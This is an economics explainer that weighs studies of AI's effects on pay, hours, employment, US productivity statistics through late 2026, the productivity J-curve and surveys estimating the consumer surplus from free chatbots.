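If AI made workers much more productive, their pay or hours should eventually change. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are useful, including marketing, IT support and teaching. They linked the answers to monthly government records of pay and hours up to December 2024, then compared the changes for workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with the changes for those that had not.

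Most employers in these occupations had encouraged the use of chatbots or introduced their own, and workers reported benefits. Yet Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out effects larger than 2 percent. Workers did take on new tasks, such as checking what the AI had written.

In an earlier version of the paper, from 2025, users reported saving about 3 percent of their working time. Even if employers had passed all of that on as higher pay, earnings would have risen by only about 3 percent, slightly above the smallest change the study could detect. Chatbots may therefore still have been useful, but the result rules out that they had already transformed these jobs by the end of 2024. The records end before AI agents became common, so this too is evidence about an earlier generation of tools.

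Chen and Stratton have the newest comparable evidence, with data to March 2026, but it covers only firms that make software. They found no effect of adopting AI agents on a firm's total employment, and they can rule out a fall of more than 2.9 percent. For engineers alone, they can rule out only a fall of more than 13.8 percent, so a substantial loss of engineering jobs is still possible.

Executives also report little change. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed almost 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80 percent said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three.

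The clearest effects so far are on people starting their careers. In 2025 Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford found in American payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to other jobs. Economists dispute how much of the decline AI caused, because interest rates rose and technology companies cut back on hiring over the same period.

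### Industrial robots

Robots spread long before chatbots did, so economists have had more time to measure their effects. In *Robots at Work* (2018), Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared 14 industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. Over that period, the number of robots rose from about 0.6 to 1.5 per million hours worked. Graetz and Michaels estimated that this added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, raising productivity by about 5 percent in total. The robots also lowered prices. They found no significant fall in total employment, although low-skilled workers did a smaller share of the work.

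Industries that are growing fast for other reasons may buy more robots, which would make robots look more useful than they are. To deal with this, Graetz and Michaels measured how much of each industry's work in 1980 was tasks that robots could later do, such as welding and painting. An industry with a lot of welding had a reason to buy robots that was unrelated to how well it was doing in the 1990s.

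Even so, the estimate looks high. An increase of 0.9 robots per million hours is about one extra robot for every 630 full-time workers. If that robot raised their output by 5 percent, it added as much output as more than 30 extra workers. A robot arm can't do that, so the estimate probably includes the effects of conveyors, software and new factory layouts firms installed at the same time.

Studies of individual firms also find large effects. Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016 and found that those that adopted robots produced 20 to 25 percent more within four years than they otherwise would have. They also employed about 10 percent more people, while manufacturers that didn't adopt robots lost jobs. The adopters therefore gained partly at the expense of their rivals, so adding up their gains would overstate the effect on the whole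 country.

Chen and Stratton's upper limit of 12 percent for software firms is lower than the Spanish figure, but their firms had used agents for about a year at most. The robots also removed a bottleneck directly, because a factory that welds faster can usually ship more cars, while programmers who write code faster still have to wait for a review. In the evidence so far, physical machines have a larger effect on each adopter's output, but software has far more adopters.

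### American productivity through the third quarter of 2026

The main official measure of US productivity covers the nonfarm business sector, which leaves out farms, government and non-profits. The figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

| Growth in output per hour, annual rate | Nonfarm business | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026, compared with the second | 4.9% | −0.5% |
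| Third quarter of 2026, compared with a year earlier | 2.4% | −0.1% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% | 0.1% |

The 4.9 percent was the fastest growth since 2020, but it is an annual rate for a single quarter, in which output per hour rose by about 1.2 percent. Growth over the whole year was 2.4 percent, so the three quarters before it must have averaged only about 1.6 percent a year. Quarterly figures also change a lot when they are revised. The bureau first estimated 3.6 percent for the same quarter, as Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported.

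The rate since 2019 is more informative. It is 0.8 percentage points higher than in the previous business cycle, but this only returns productivity growth to near its average of 2.2 percent since 1947. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that most of the pickup came from causes that predate generative AI. They consider AI's effect on national productivity small so far but expect it to become large.

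The gap between the two columns is weak evidence that software is advancing quickly while physical work stands still. Manufacturing was already falling behind by 1.4 points a year between 2007 and 2019, when hardly anybody used generative AI, compared with 2.0 points a year since then. The bureau also warns that it calculates manufacturing output differently, so the columns aren't directly comparable.

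Total factor productivity leaves out gains from buying more equipment, and a version from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco also tries to leave out gains from working existing staff and machines harder. That version grew by only 0.07 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity grew by about 2.5 percent, according to *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. This is strong evidence against a large efficiency gain that year, although economists can't directly observe how hard people and machines are working, and the estimates change as new data arrive.

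The economist Alex Imas reads the data differently. In his running review of the evidence, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, he at first said that the gains in trials weren't yet visible in national figures. In March 2026, after a large upward revision to the data, he wrote that the gains were beginning to show.

### The building boom and gains in efficiency

AI can raise GDP in two ways. Companies' spending on data centres creates demand for builders and equipment, and workers who use AI may produce more per hour. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, estimated the effect of the spending. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to simulate what would have happened without the boom.

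By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. Furman assumes that 75 percent of it went on imports. GDP counts only what a country produces itself, so a server from Taiwan adds to investment and subtracts the same amount through imports. The part made in the United States is:

1.3% × 0.25 ≈ 0.3% of GDP

The full model gives the same result. Builders and suppliers spend their extra income, which adds to GDP, but the Federal Reserve responds with higher interest rates, which hold back other investment such as housing. Rising share prices have also made people richer and more willing to spend. Together, the building boom and the stock market have raised GDP by about 0.6 percent and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

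None of this is a gain in efficiency. Furman leaves out any benefit to the firms that use AI, and he calls the signs of such a benefit "debatable and not large". He warns that the result comes from a single model, in which an end to both booms would take about half a percentage point off growth in the following year without causing a recession.

In July 2026 Furman put a rough number on the second effect, saying that AI had perhaps added about 0.5 percentage points to productivity in total since 2019, as 冯 (2026) reports in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*. His figure is a judgement, not a measurement. If nearly all of the gain came after the release of ChatGPT, it amounts to about 0.14 points a year, less than half of what Graetz and Michaels estimated for industrial robots. But robots had been in factories for thirty years by 1993, while ChatGPT was less than four years old when Furman spoke.

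### The J-curve

In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson suggest why a useful technology might not show up in the statistics at first. They argue that firms have to invest heavily in new routines, training and data before they benefit from a broad technology, as factory owners did with electric motors. National accounts count a new machine as investment but mostly leave out the time that staff spend redesigning their work.

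Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each producing one unit a year. For two years it assigns ten of them to reorganise the business around AI.

| Year | Workers making products | Workers reorganising | Measured output | Output including the reorganisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 94.5 | 104.5 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 110 | 110 |

In year 1 measured productivity falls by 10 percent, although everybody is working as effectively as before. By year 3 it has risen above its starting point, which gives the curve its J shape. Official figures then overstate growth, showing 16 percent in year 3 when the firm really improved by about 5 percent, because they include the benefits of the reorganisation in that year but never counted its cost. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson calculated that official figures understated the level of American total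 factor productivity by 15.9 percent at the end of 2017 because they missed this kind of computer-related investment.

Brynjolfsson believes the United States has begun to reach the rising part of the curve, which he calls the harvest phase (Ma 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). He points to fast productivity growth in 2025. But if firms were now benefiting from uncounted past investment, measured total factor productivity should be rising quickly, and by the San Francisco measure it barely moved. Those figures fit an economy still near the bottom of the curve, or one in which AI has had little effect.

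The theory's main weakness as an account of AI so far is that, before the upturn, a slow start caused by hidden investment looks the same as a technology that doesn't work very well. To tell them apart, researchers need to measure the investment, for example by asking firms how many hours their staff spend on training and reorganisation. If the theory is right, firms that put in more hours should have a deeper dip and a stronger recovery than similar firms. If the recovery does not come within a few years, the theory is wrong for AI.

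Kristina McElheran and colleagues found such a pattern in census data on American manufacturers between 2017 and 2021. Firms that adopted AI became less productive at first, and the earliest adopters later grew faster. These firms mostly used AI to inspect products and predict breakdowns, in factories with a lot of machinery to rearrange. Chen and Stratton found no clear dip after software firms adopted agents, although their data count completed tasks, not sales, and software firms may have less to reorganise. Furman thinks that some companies are on the way down the curve, that most have hardly started and that perhaps 10 percent already gain a great deal. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) links early productivity gains to organisation capital, the routines and know-how a firm builds up. The theory depends on this kind of asset.

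### Why free services barely count in GDP

GDP adds up what buyers pay for finished goods and services. It rises by $20 when someone pays $20 for a month of ChatGPT, but not when someone else uses the free version to plan a holiday. Suppose the chatbot company pays a cloud company $2 for the computing behind those free answers. Statisticians measure each company's contribution as its sales minus what it buys from other firms. The cloud company contributes $2 (if it buys nothing from other firms) and the chatbot company minus $2, so the free service adds nothing to GDP.

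Advertising doesn't change this much. If a shoe company pays for the advertisement beside the answer, statisticians count the payment as a cost of making and selling shoes, which are already in GDP at their full price. A free service can even reduce GDP when people stop paying for the thing it replaces, as many did with printed encyclopaedias.

GDP does not include consumer surplus, the value that users get from a good beyond what they pay for it. A person who would pay $30 for something that costs $20 has a surplus of $10. If it were free, the surplus would be $30.

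Economists cannot use what people pay for a free chatbot to measure its value, so they need another method. *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis, 2018) develops one based on how much money people would need in return for giving something up. The researchers offer each person a randomly chosen sum to go without a service for a month, and the share who refuse at each price traces a demand curve.

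According to slides by Collis, 55.9 percent of users would refuse $1 to give up AI chatbots for a month, 42.1 percent would refuse $20 and 12.2 percent would refuse even $400. Someone who refuses $20 but accepts $55 values the month at between those amounts, so the average value is the area under the demand curve. Joining the published points with straight lines and stopping at $400 gives $98 a month, the average the researchers use.

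| Part of the curve | Share who refuse, from start to end | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| $0 to $20 | 100% to 42.1% | $9.50 |
| $20 to $55 | 42.1% to 28.4% | $12.30 |
| $55 to $150 | 28.4% to 27.5% | $26.60 |
| $150 to $400 | 27.5% to 12.2% | $49.60 |

With 82.3 million American users in 2024, this comes to:

82.3 million × $98 × 12 months ≈ $97 billion a year

AI companies' American revenue from these tools was about $7 billion in 2024, so by this estimate users received about 93 percent of the total benefit. By March 2026 the average value per user had risen to $124.50 a month and the number of users to 115 million, for a total of $172 billion a year, or about half a percent of GDP. *What is generative AI worth?*, by Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, reports a later survey wave in which the value per user fell slightly between March and July 2026, so the total grew only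 because more people used AI.

### Whether $172 billion is too high

These totals may overstate the value several times over, because people usually demand much more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. A 2014 review by Tuba Tunçel and James Hammitt found that the first amount is about three times the second on average, though the gap is smaller for everyday goods. Dividing the $172 billion estimate by three would reduce it to about $57 billion. The method behind these totals once put the typical value of a year of search engines at $17,530, more than half of a typical American's income at the time. People may sincerely want that much to go without search engines for a year, but most could not afford to pay it.

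A minority of users also accounts for most of the total. The blogger stevenc81 points out that the median answer in the March 2026 survey was $11.40 a month, less than a tenth of the average. The average is still the right number to multiply by the number of users, since a few people may get a great deal out of AI. But half of the $98 for 2024 comes from the part of the curve between $150 and $400, which is based on only two points. If no user truly valued a month of access at more than $150, the average would be $48 and the total for 2024 would be about $48 billion. The calculation also ignores any value above $400, which pushes the estimate down.

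The surplus also overlaps with GDP. A freelance designer might refuse $400 to give up AI for a month because she would lose that much in fees. GDP already includes those fees, so adding the full surplus to it would count them twice. There is no such overlap for someone who uses a chatbot mainly for recipes or to settle arguments, but the surveys' published totals don't separate the two kinds of use.
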